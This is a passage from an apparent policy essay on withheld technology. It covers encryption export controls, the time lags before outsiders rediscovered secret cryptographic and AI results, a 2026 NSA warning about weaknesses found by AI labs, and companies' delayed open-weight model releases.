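The program chose a random 64-bit key for each message, encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key that the government had supplied, and attached the result to the message. Only the government had the matching private key, so only it could recover the 24 bits this way. It would then have to search for the other 40, which would take the machine in the earlier example an hour and a half on average. Anyone else would have to search for all 64 bits, which would take the same machine about 2,900 years.

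Lotus also had to stop users from deleting the attachment. The receiving program could not decrypt the 24 bits, but it had the whole message key and the government's public key, so it could encrypt the same bits again and check that the results matched. If they did not, it would not open the message. Kaufman conceded that a user could defeat the check by altering the software at both ends.

The deal protected foreign customers better from criminals, but not from the NSA. *Lotus, NSA sing in same key* (1996), a press report, said the deal conceded the agency's right to spy on foreign targets. The deal also created a new weakness, because anyone who stole the government's private key would reduce every international customer's encryption to 40 bits at once. Lotus said it still opposed the export regulations.

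### Were the controls working?

Officials argued that encryption could hide the communications of terrorists, drug smugglers and hostile governments. That argument supported export controls only if these groups could not get equally good encryption elsewhere, so both sides began counting and testing foreign products.

The Commerce Department and the NSA finished a joint study in July 1995 and published a declassified version in January 1996. The NSA tested 28 foreign products and found that some were less secure than advertised, according to the press release reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *PRD/NSC 48*. American companies still dominated the world software market, but buyers sometimes preferred a foreign program with an impressive label to an American one that was openly weak, because they could not judge a product's real strength. According to the study, the controls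 might also have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their ordinary software.

A survey by Trusted Information Systems found 656 foreign encryption products in 29 countries by December 1997. Eighteen months later, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) raised the count to 805 products in 35 countries. At least 167 of them used ciphers that the researchers considered strong, such as triple DES, which applies the DES cipher three times. The researchers judged foreign and American products to be comparable in quality on average.

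Their survey had limits. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of it, and two of the five researchers worked for a division of Network Associates, which by then employed Zimmermann. The team found most of the new products by searching the web, and it did not measure how many people used them. Still, even a small fraction of 167 strong products would have been enough for a criminal or a foreign army that wanted strong encryption.

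Hoffman and colleagues also repeat an example from a government advisory committee. Brokat, a German company that had barely existed four years earlier, entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking. Encryption brought in a tenth of its revenue or less, so the export controls had helped a foreign rival build a business much larger than the encryption sales they covered.

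What most people used was better evidence that the controls worked. Though hostile to the policy, Kaufman admitted in a paper for Lotus that it had succeeded by "one very important measure": no encryption system was in mass use worldwide, and most communications were still unprotected. That greatly helps an intelligence agency that collects traffic in bulk, even if its most careful targets encrypt everything. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains how the controls also affected Americans. Most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product, so the Clinton administration promised easier exports to encourage them to build in key recovery, a way for authorities to obtain the decryption key, hoping they would sell the same product at home.

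The administration relaxed its export controls in stages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In late 1996 it moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department and eased the rules for products with key recovery and for sales to financial institutions. In 1998 it relaxed the controls on 56-bit encryption generally, more than a year after volunteers publicly broke a 56-bit key. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review.

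The new regulations took effect on 14 January 2000 but kept some controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists them: a review before sale, reports after export, and a licensing process for strong encryption going to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern". However, there was no longer a legal reason to give ordinary browser users abroad a weaker version.

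It is hard to tell how much Fortify or Cryptozilla contributed to the change. They made the policy look foolish, and public contests to break encryption keys made it impossible to claim that 40-bit encryption was secure. But American industry also had reason to lobby because it was losing business to companies such as Brokat, and the growth of online commerce gave the government a reason to listen.

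### FREAK and Logjam

The full and export versions of a program had to be able to communicate, so Lotus's North American and international editions used the longest key that both could handle. SSL worked in a similar way, so an American website had to support weak encryption if it wanted foreign customers. After 2000 it no longer needed to, but many server operators left the old modes switched on, and software makers kept the code for them.

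In March 2015 researchers at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, and Microsoft disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the connection, such as a public wireless network, could alter the opening messages between a browser and a website so that the site supplied an export-grade, 512-bit RSA key. RSA is a public-key cipher whose keys must be far longer than those of DES for the same strength. Bugs in several popular browsers made them accept the key when they should have refused it. Breaking it cost about $100 in rented computing and let the attacker read or change what passed between the user and the site. Scans at the University of Michigan found that more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade RSA.

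Logjam followed in May 2015. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) describes how it exploited the export-grade mode of Diffie–Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself, so even a browser without bugs could be tricked. Most of the vulnerable servers also used the same few published numbers. After about a week of preparatory calculation on one of those numbers, an attacker could break individual connections that used it in about a minute. The attack affected 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular web domains.

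Many of the people at risk were Americans using modern browsers capable of strong encryption. The government had weakened encryption for foreigners, but fifteen years after it dropped that policy, software that still supported the weak export versions put users in every country at risk.

### How far the comparison carries

The law created the gap between the two versions. DES was a published standard and textbooks described RSA, so Young needed skill and patience but did not have to discover anything. He also did not need much computing power. EleutherAI, by contrast, knew roughly how OpenAI had built GPT-3 but could not afford to train a model of that size. The two days it took to produce Cryptozilla are therefore a poor guide to how quickly outsiders could match a withheld AI model, even one whose design is public.

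Fortify is closer to a partial release. Netscape shipped full-strength encryption with a small restriction on its use, and McKay removed the restriction without rebuilding anything. MIT and the Mozilla developers removed the encryption itself, so outsiders had to supply their own. It is harder to tell whether an ability that an AI model seems to lack is switched off or absent, because nobody can search the weights for calls to a routine.

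The two cases also differ in who is harmed by withholding. Strong encryption mostly protects its user, so withholding it left foreign bank customers exposed to thieves, in exchange for intelligence that the US government could not describe in public. A model withheld because it is good at breaking into computers could be used to attack other people. Withholding it also deprives defenders of a useful tool, so the difference is one of degree, but the harm done by export-grade encryption does not show that withholding such a model would be equally harmful.

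The companies also did not want the delay to last. PGP Inc. printed its code in a typeface designed for scanners, and Lotus published details of how a compromise it disliked worked. A developer that believes in its reasons for withholding a model would not help outsiders in this way, and might get a longer delay than the NSA did.

The controls affected ordinary users much more than determined ones. By late 1997 anyone abroad could get the same encryption as an American by running Fortify, which was free and quick to install, but most people use a browser as it comes, so they had the weaker version until the law changed. That was useful to an agency collecting unprotected messages in bulk, but much less useful against a terrorist or a hostile army, who had a strong reason to install Fortify.

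## How long did secret or withheld research stay ahead of public research?

The programmers who restored export-grade encryption to full strength knew what they were missing because the full version's design was public. Outsiders may not know that a secret discovery exists, so its lead can be measured from either the discovery or its announcement. The rediscovery lag is the time from the secret discovery until an outsider independently makes the same discovery. The replication lag is the time from a public announcement, with the method or working program still private, until an outsider matches the result. If an agency announces nothing, there is only a rediscovery lag. When a company publishes a paper but keeps the program private, outsiders can usually measure only the replication lag, because companies seldom disclose when they first had a result.

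### The attack that IBM knew about

Around 1974, a team at IBM developed DES, the cipher that MIT later had to strip from Kerberos. The NSA gave technical advice, and the US government adopted the cipher as a standard in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm, but IBM did not explain how it had chosen the tables at the cipher's core. Many people suspected a trapdoor, a deliberate weakness that would let the NSA read encrypted messages.

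Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, wrote twenty years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM had designed the tables to resist a technique now called differential cryptanalysis, which nobody had published at the time.

DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds. Each round combines part of the message with part of the key using an operation called XOR, which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. It then looks up the result in eight tables. Someone who doesn't know the key k cannot follow a single message a through this process. But the difference between two messages, a and b, is easier to follow because the key cancels out:

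(a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) = a XOR b

The tables change the difference but don't completely hide it, because a given input difference makes some output differences more likely than others. An attacker who can make the target machine encrypt an enormous number of chosen pairs will eventually find one that took the most likely path through the rounds, and can work back from it to parts of the key. IBM made every path unlikely by requiring that, of the 32 possible pairs of inputs with a given difference, no more than eight produce the same output difference.

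The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir estimated that breaking full DES this way would take about 1.6 × 10^14 chosen messages. A machine encrypting a million messages a second would take five years to produce them.

IBM kept its design rules private after discussions with the NSA. Publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and reduced the United States' advantage over other countries in code-breaking.

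Public researchers rediscovered the technique in steps. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a short version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, and Biham and Shamir began their own work that year. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES at a conference in 1989 without revealing the method. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, in an attack on a newer version of FEAL, and papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed. The lag was therefore about fourteen years, or sixteen counting to publication. The NSA's lead may have been longer, because Coppersmith does not say when the agency first learned of the technique.

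The design of DES is evidence for Coppersmith's account, although he had an obvious interest in clearing the cipher of suspicion and admits to strong opinions about its history. Biham and Shamir had already noticed that DES resisted their attack surprisingly well and that small changes made it much weaker, which is hard to explain unless its designers knew about the attack.

During those years anyone could study the finished cipher, and other researchers worked out several of IBM's design rules by analysing its tables. But without the published reasons for the design, outsiders had too little information to find the attack quickly, and they designed ciphers such as FEAL without the protection that IBM had built into DES.

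### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had a shorter lead with a more famous discovery, public-key encryption. Older ciphers require both sides to share a secret key before they can communicate, which is difficult for an army or a bank with thousands of correspondents. Public-key encryption avoids this by giving each person a public key that others use to encrypt messages to them and a private key that they use to decrypt those messages.

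James Ellis proposed public-key cryptography in a secret GCHQ report in 1970. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical system equivalent to RSA, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found what became Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published their method in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA in 1977. The secret work was ahead by about six years on the general idea, four on RSA and two on Diffie–Hellman.

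Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, according to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a US government profile. GCHQ did not acknowledge the work until 1 December 1997, in a paper by Ellis, who had died a few days earlier. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) treated the account as GCHQ's claim, which was fair because the agency was the only source for its dates.

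The difference from the fourteen years for differential cryptanalysis probably has much to do with how many people had reason to work on each problem. Anyone planning a large computer network would run into the problem of distributing keys. Discovering differential cryptanalysis required serious work on breaking ciphers, which few people outside the intelligence agencies did in the 1970s.

GCHQ also seems to have gained less from secrecy. There is no public evidence that it used Cocks's system before outsiders published their own. Unlike an unpublished attack, which lets an agency read other people's messages, an unpublished way of protecting messages helps only if the agency uses it.

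The discoveries themselves became public long before it was known that GCHQ and IBM had already made them. IBM's earlier knowledge was revealed after about twenty years, and GCHQ's after more than twenty. For most of that time, people who thought they were leading the field could not have known that someone had made the same discoveries before them.

### A correction without an explanation

In 1993 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, published SHA, a hash function that the NSA had designed. A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short string of bits that serves as a fingerprint. A digital signature usually covers only the fingerprint, so a forger who can construct two files with the same fingerprint, called a collision, can get one file signed and attach the signature to the other.

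In April 1995, NIST replaced the original standard, now known as SHA-0, with SHA-1. The only difference was a one-bit shift in the step that expands the message before scrambling it. The NSA said the change corrected a security flaw but did not describe the flaw.

In 1998, the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux found a likely explanation for the added shift. SHA's fingerprints are 160 bits long, so finding a collision by trial should take about 2^80 attempts. Chabaud and Joux showed how to find one in SHA-0 with about 2^61, roughly half a million times fewer, but the attack did not work on the version with the shift. Even against SHA-0, it required too much computation to carry out at the time, and Joux and several colleagues produced an actual collision only in 2004.

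Outsiders found the flaw more than three years after the revised standard appeared, even though the NSA had told them that one existed and the correction showed them where to look. The agency must have found it between 1993, when the first standard came out, and April 1995, so rediscovery took three to five years. That is much less than the fourteen years for differential cryptanalysis, and by the 1990s far more people were studying ciphers in public. The NSA may have had other weaknesses in mind too, though the outsiders' attack fits the correction very closely.

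### The bird flu papers

Two papers on H5N1 bird flu were withheld until the people who had asked for this changed their minds. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin submitted papers on how the virus might become able to spread between mammals. Fouchier had already described his result at a conference that September. On 20 December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work.

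The board feared that the details could help someone cause a pandemic. Supporters of publication argued that health laboratories needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. To address both concerns, the board proposed that the government send the full papers to people with a legitimate need for them.

Nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing the papers only with approved recipients. In February 2012, the World Health Organization convened a meeting in Geneva, mostly of influenza researchers, which concluded that restricted distribution was impractical and that the journals should eventually publish in full. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, in which countries, and how to stop recipients from passing the papers on. Meta faced this last problem in 2023, when it gave LLaMA's weights to approved researchers and a copy leaked within about a week.

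In late March the advisory board reviewed revised manuscripts and additional information about the risks and benefits. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him an export licence. The details stayed out of print for four to six months after the board's first recommendation.

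No outside group replicated the work in that time, so the case doesn't show how long replication would have taken. The research had also stopped, because leading influenza scientists had agreed in January to a voluntary pause that lasted about a year. In cryptography, nobody could have asked every capable outsider to stop.

### AlphaZero and AlphaFold 3

DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published the method behind AlphaZero but did not release the program. Its December 2017 paper reported that AlphaZero had learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. In a hundred games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 28 and lost none. Some chess programmers objected that Stockfish had played with unfavourable settings, but they could not repeat the match without AlphaZero.

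Gary Linscott, a Stockfish programmer, announced an open imitation called Leela Chess Zero about five weeks later. He adapted Leela Zero, which Gian-Carlo Pascutto had written to reproduce an earlier DeepMind program for Go, so most of the code already existed. The developers still had to generate training games. DeepMind had used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors for AlphaZero's games, while Leela's developers asked volunteers to run the program on their own computers.

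Leela progressed slowly at first, finishing last in the lowest division of a major computer chess tournament in April 2018 after losing 25 of its 28 games. In February 2019 it lost the tournament's hundred-game final to Stockfish by one point, and in May it won the next final by 53.5 to 46.5.

On that evidence, the replication lag was 14 to 17 months. Leela may have caught up earlier, because it was playing newer and stronger versions of Stockfish than AlphaZero had faced in its main matches, but DeepMind never entered AlphaZero in a public tournament, so no tournament result can confirm this. The idea had been public from the start, so almost all of the delay was time spent generating games and improving the program.

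AlphaFold 3 took outsiders much less time. The program predicts the shapes that proteins form with other molecules, including possible drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 without releasing the code. Scientists could use a website that limited the number of predictions per day, excluded most drug-like molecules and barred commercial work. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind said the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery.

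Many scientists were angry, partly because DeepMind had released the code of the previous AlphaFold and *Nature* normally expects authors to share their code. More than a thousand people signed a protest letter. Within days DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months. It did so on 11 November, and let academics, but not companies, apply for the weights.

Several groups had already built their own versions of AlphaFold 3. Baidu, the Chinese technology company, published HelixFold3 in August and described its accuracy as comparable. The American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 on 9 September, four months after the *Nature* paper. On PoseBusters, a test of whether a program places a small molecule correctly against a protein, Chai-1 succeeded 77% of the time and AlphaFold 3 76%. The test contains a little over 400 structures, so the programs differed by about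 four structures and were effectively level on that task. Chai made the comparison itself, and the result is little guide to accuracy on other kinds of molecule. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 on 17 November and reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's. DeepMind's code had come out six days earlier, but Boltz-1 still mattered because companies could use it freely.

DeepMind made its promise months before the reproductions appeared, so they cannot have caused it. The protest letter is a likelier cause. As with GPT-2, the developer had already planned to release more by the time outsiders matched its work.

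### Google's quantum circuits

In March 2026 Google tried to announce a result about elliptic-curve cryptography without revealing how it had obtained it. This cryptography protects Bitcoin and many web connections, but a large enough quantum computer could break it. Google's researchers had found circuits (sequences of quantum operations) that would reduce the computing resources needed for the attack. They published the resource estimates so that defenders could plan, along with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets readers check that the researchers have such circuits without seeing them. Google Research wrote in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that the company had consulted the US government and wanted to avoid "providing a roadmap for bad actors".

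The smaller circuit needed at most 1,175 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum information) and 2.7 million of the most resource-intensive operations, according to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026). On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published complete circuits of his own in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). He reported that they used about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer of the resource-intensive operations.

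Craig Gidney, who had made the original discovery, congratulated him the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Gidney dates his discovery to about a year earlier, so the rediscovery lag was roughly twelve months and the replication lag two months. Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the secret lasted only a few days, but Gidney's dates are more reliable because he was involved and the preprint is dated.

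Gidney had not expected the secret to last the year. Four months before the announcement, the team had published a technique for multiplying numbers more efficiently in a different quantum algorithm. Multiplication is also the most resource-intensive part of the elliptic-curve circuit, and Schrottenloher saw that the technique could be used there. Keegan Ryan and colleagues also found bugs in the proof's code that let them "prove" false claims, including that the attack needed none of the resource-intensive operations. Google corrected the bugs in April.

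Others soon reported lower figures. In September, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) described a circuit with 1,419 qubits and an average of 1.36 million resource-intensive operations. Google's comparable circuit had limits of 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million such operations. Long and colleagues do not claim a strict improvement, because the two groups counted and tested differently.

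### Does announcing a result speed up the search?

| Result | Known privately | Announced | Matched outside | Rediscovery lag | Replication lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 | 1994 | 1988–90 | 14–16 years | none |
| RSA | 1973 | 1997 | 1977 | 4 years | none |
| Diffie–Hellman | 1974 | 1997 | 1976 | 2 years | none |
| Flaw in SHA-0 | 1993–95 | by 1995 | 1998 | 3–5 years | over 3 years |
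| AlphaZero | by December 2017 | December 2017 | February–May 2019 | unknown | 14–17 months |
| AlphaFold 3 | by May 2024 | May 2024 | September 2024 | unknown | 4 months |
| Google's circuits | mid-2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 | about 12 months | 2 months |

Where the replication lag is "none", outsiders had found the result before anyone announced the secret version.

Outsiders generally matched the announced results sooner, but the comparison is unfair. Most of the announced results are recent, and far more people now work in these fields, with better computers. DeepMind's papers also described its methods in detail, so outsiders learned much more than that the programs existed. The table can also include only secrets that ended. If an agency made a discovery in 1980 that nobody else has made since, its lag is already longer than any in the table, but outsiders have no way to count it.

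There is still good reason to expect an announcement to help. Suppose that settling a question would take a research team one year, and that the team puts the chance of a solution at one in ten. It would expect to spend ten years on ten such questions for each success. If someone credible then announces that a solution exists, the expected time falls to one year. More teams will think the work worth starting, even though it is no easier. Gidney gives the example of George Dantzig, a mathematician who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Gidney also thinks publicity could increase the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold in a field as small as quantum computing, and reports that his team's paper led directly to a public competition on the same circuits.

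The timing of Schrottenloher's paper is only weak evidence that Google's announcement prompted it. Outsiders had the published clue for about six months, four before the announcement and two after. Even if the announcement had made no difference and the rediscovery was equally likely at any time in those six months, there was a one-in-three chance that it would come in the last two. The paper's content is stronger evidence. Schrottenloher set out to match Google's figures, adopted the overall design Google had described, and measured his success against Google's totals. He probably would not have written that paper in that month without the announcement.

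SHA-0 shows how little an announcement can help when the remaining work is hard. Cryptographers knew that the flaw existed, who had found it and which step it involved, but they still needed years. OpenAI had published a description of GPT-3, but BLOOM took 26 months because training a model of that size was so expensive. Shamir's 1989 demonstration is harder to interpret. Murphy published the method the next year, but he was attacking the cipher that den Boer had already partly broken, and Coppersmith's chronology does not connect Murphy's publication to the demonstration.

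An announcement therefore seems to save outsiders the most time when they have the resources for the work and lack only a reason to begin or an idea of where to look. It saves much less when they need a new theory or a lot of computing power. People who warn the public usually also have to say what to do about the danger, and that advice can be a better clue than the warning.

### The warning of December 2026

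On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer ciphers that should resist quantum computers. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the announcement, which credited AI companies with disclosing discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

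Outside cryptographers began narrowing down the possibilities on the first day by comparing the NSA's older advice with the list of systems it had to recommend in the meantime. Within hours, Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the most common elliptic curves, those with 256-bit keys, were probably broken or much weaker than thought. Steven Bellovin of Columbia University agreed in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that some curves had become suspect. The agency still accepted RSA with long keys, which suggested to him that AI had made no progress on factoring large numbers, the problem RSA depends on. By 5 December, the day of the joint statement, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, was examining what one rumoured attack would mean for 256-bit curves.

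The companies have not confirmed these inferences. If the inferences are correct, other researchers have learned from the warning that an attack exists and roughly where to look, as they did from the correction to SHA in 1995. This would have been hard to avoid, because a warning that did not indicate which systems to replace would have been nearly useless to the people who have to replace them.

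The replication lag has lasted only days so far, so its final length is unknown. The rediscovery lag between the companies is also unknown because they have kept their dates secret. They do not say in their joint statement that they found the same weaknesses. If they did, one rediscovered the other's result within months at most, since both made their findings "in recent months". Even if the weaknesses differ, two laboratories found them at nearly the same time, which makes it more likely that a third will follow. A rival with a comparable model may not need the years of human work that Chabaud and Joux put into SHA-0.

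Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. They defend their own testing by saying that it gives defenders time. In support, they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whose *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that stress-testing cryptography makes it stronger.

Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, so they need the methods to stay private for up to seven months. Outsiders took longer than that to explain the flaw in SHA-0, but less time to match AlphaFold 3 or Google's circuits. Organisations that move their systems more slowly need the methods to stay private for longer.

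For some messages, no delay in publishing a way to break a cipher will be long enough. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic to read later, and the owner of a message recorded under a weak cipher cannot re-encrypt that copy. Withholding the method protects the message only until somebody else finds the method. Bellovin points out that this matters little for a shopping history but a great deal for government secrets meant to last 75 years.

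## What happens when a developer opens old versions and keeps the newest closed?

Most of the withheld work described so far became public because outsiders matched it, someone leaked it, or its owner gave in to pressure. Developers that adopt a rolling delay instead decide in advance when to release each version. Every version eventually becomes public, but the public always has an older version than the developer does.

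Suppose a company launches a new version every six months and opens each one a year after its launch. The best public version will always be two versions behind the newest. If the company launches every three months instead, the same delay leaves the public four versions behind.

Some companies set a fixed date for opening each version, while others open the previous version whenever they launch a new one. If a company with fixed dates stops developing, it loses its lead once the last date passes. A company that follows the second rule never has to open its last version if it stops launching new ones.

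### Ghostscript and the Business Source License

Software companies have used rolling delays since the 1990s. Schoen, Vasile and Fogel surveyed the practice in *Delayed Open Source Publication* (2024) for the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. They counted only planned delays, in which a company first distributes a program under a restrictive licence and later publishes the source code under an open one.

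An early example is Ghostscript, a program that prepares PostScript and PDF files for printers and screens. Its author, L. Peter Deutsch, objected to companies profiting from his work without paying, particularly makers of fax software who shipped Ghostscript with their products. He put new versions under a licence that did not allow commercial redistribution. About a year later, he released each version under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone sell a program if they also pass on its source code and the same rights.

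Schoen and colleagues date this arrangement to around 1998. It may be older, since *Not the Gnu General Public License*, a notice from Deutsch's company, Aladdin Enterprises, singles out the versions created before June 1993 as all being under the GPL. The company did not commit to continuing the arrangement, and its *Conditions to distribute Ghostscript in a commercial context* says only that it "may choose" to put later versions under the GPL.

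In 2006 Ghostscript's owners dropped the delay and began offering each new version under the GPL and a paid licence at the same time. They had found that their customers, mostly companies building Ghostscript into their own products, were paying to avoid the GPL's conditions. Those customers would pay whether the free version was new or a year old, so the delay earned the owners nothing. Deutsch believed they still reserved some faster components for paying customers, which would make the new arrangement a partial release.

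The Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB wrote in 2016, makes a delay harder to abandon. A company using it publishes the source code immediately, but by default nobody may run the program in a working business without a separate licence. Many companies relax this rule for everyone except their direct competitors. Each version also carries a fixed "change date", on which an open licence replaces the restrictive one automatically. Schoen and colleagues list sixteen well-known projects that use the licence, with delays of two to five years. Half of them chose four years. Sentry, which makes software for tracking errors, started with three years and in November 2023 moved to a licence of its own with a delay of two. (Sentry helped pay for the survey, though Schoen and colleagues say this did not influence them.)

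The game developer id Software published the source code of several generations of its games, including Doom and Quake, after the games had lost most of their commercial value. Game developers who do this usually keep the graphics and sound proprietary, so the release is partial as well as late. Schoen and colleagues do not treat this practice as a central example because developers rarely committed to a date.

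The survey by Schoen and colleagues cannot show how often companies keep such promises, because it is a selective collection of examples. Also, at least nine of the sixteen projects had adopted the Business Source License too recently for any version to have reached its change date by January 2024, when the survey came out. Schoen and colleagues do note that conditional promises, such as opening a program once the developer finds funding, are not always kept.

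These delays differ from withholding a model's weights because anyone could read and run Ghostscript, or a program under the Business Source License, from the first day. The delay applied only to permission for certain commercial uses, which matters to a company that might be sued but hardly at all to a criminal. The software cases are therefore good evidence about commercial incentives, but not about whether a delay can keep a dangerous ability from someone who wants to misuse it. A change date would also do little for a closed model, because people need the file before they can use the new permission.

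### Grok 3 is overdue

For a while xAI seemed to be opening its older models on a rolling delay. It opened Grok 1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in 2025. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reports that the Grok 2.5 licence limits commercial products derived from the model. In August 2025 Musk promised to open Grok 3 as well, and that release was due around February 2026.

That month someone asked Musk on X whether xAI would open Grok 3, and he answered "Yes". TechBriefly (2026) wrote that this fulfilled his earlier pledge, but he had only repeated it. *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, an undated summary of a Reddit discussion, reports that the weights were still unreleased about a year after the original promise. This is a weak source, but Reddit users could easily have checked whether the weights were available to download.

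PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) reported that the newest Grok model, Grok 4.5, would reach the public on 9 July. A few days later, according to Willison's *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (2026), the company published the source code of Grok Build, a command-line tool, after users discovered that it could upload whole folders of their private files. The code lets people inspect the tool, but it does not include the weights of any Grok model.

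xAI may still release Grok 3's weights. The model came out in February 2025 and was already about eighteen months old when the Reddit users complained, whereas Grok 2.5 was roughly a year old when xAI opened it.

### Meta opens its best model, then launches a better one

Meta had published open Llama models for years before it launched Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*). Meta said it hoped to open later versions, but The Next Web (2026) suspected that the company no longer wanted to share its design advances while it was trying to catch up with its rivals.

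*Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 10 August Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Meta published them on 15 October, just over nine weeks later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-parameter model that had received additional safety training and could run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this model is the version Meta had promised.

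Three days before Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 for download in October, it launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which customers could use only through Meta's own services. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares that model with Muse Spark 1.3, so version 1.2 was no longer the newest Spark either. Meta kept its promise to release version 1.2, which was its best model when it made the promise in August but not when people could download it.

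### Alibaba and Google

On 3 August 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, then its most powerful model, and said it would publish the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Fifteen weeks later it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, and kept the weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026) adds that Alibaba said smaller Qwen4 models would arrive soon. If Alibaba opens those and keeps Qwen4-Max closed permanently, it will have gone from delaying the release of its flagship's weights by about a week to releasing only the weights of smaller models.

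Google already divides its models roughly like this. It publishes the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models, and offers its stronger Gemini models as a closed service. Nolan lists Google with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that generally keep their most advanced models closed. Google does not release old Gemini models as Gemma after a set time, so this is not a rolling delay. Gemma can improve without Google publishing the weights of any Gemini model.

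### When does a delay pay?

Schoen and colleagues conclude that delaying open release works best for software that improves quickly and whose newest features are worth paying for. If a year-old version is good enough for most users, few will pay for the latest one. AI models improve quickly, so a developer can open last year's model and lose few of the customers who need the best. In return, outsiders build on its work. Nolan notes that Llama gave Meta influence over the industry, even though rivals earned more by selling access to closed models.

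Opening the newest model costs a developer more than opening an old one, because other companies can sell access to it without having paid to train it. Seven outside platforms offered Muse Spark Open on the day Meta released it. Several database companies had adopted the Business Source License to prevent this kind of competition. Meta's licence also restricts some commercial use, though many developers can use the model for free.

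These incentives can keep a gap stable for years, as long as no rival gives away something better than the developer's old model. Once a rival does, the old model attracts few users and little goodwill. In an essay accompanying Meta's August promise, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that American open models should be the best in the world. He was responding to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose open models had come close to the best American ones. Jiang similarly presented the release of Grok 2.5 as a challenge to China's lead in open models. That release came soon after OpenAI released its own open models.

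Meta probably had other reasons besides competition. Nolan points out that Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it wanted to regain momentum and win government support. A company with fewer paying customers for its best model loses less by giving that model away. The same reasoning may explain why Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max just as it announced that the model had beaten American and Chinese rivals at coding. However, Alibaba's own charts show that Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Alibaba's change of policy fits this explanation, but a single decision isn't enough to establish it.

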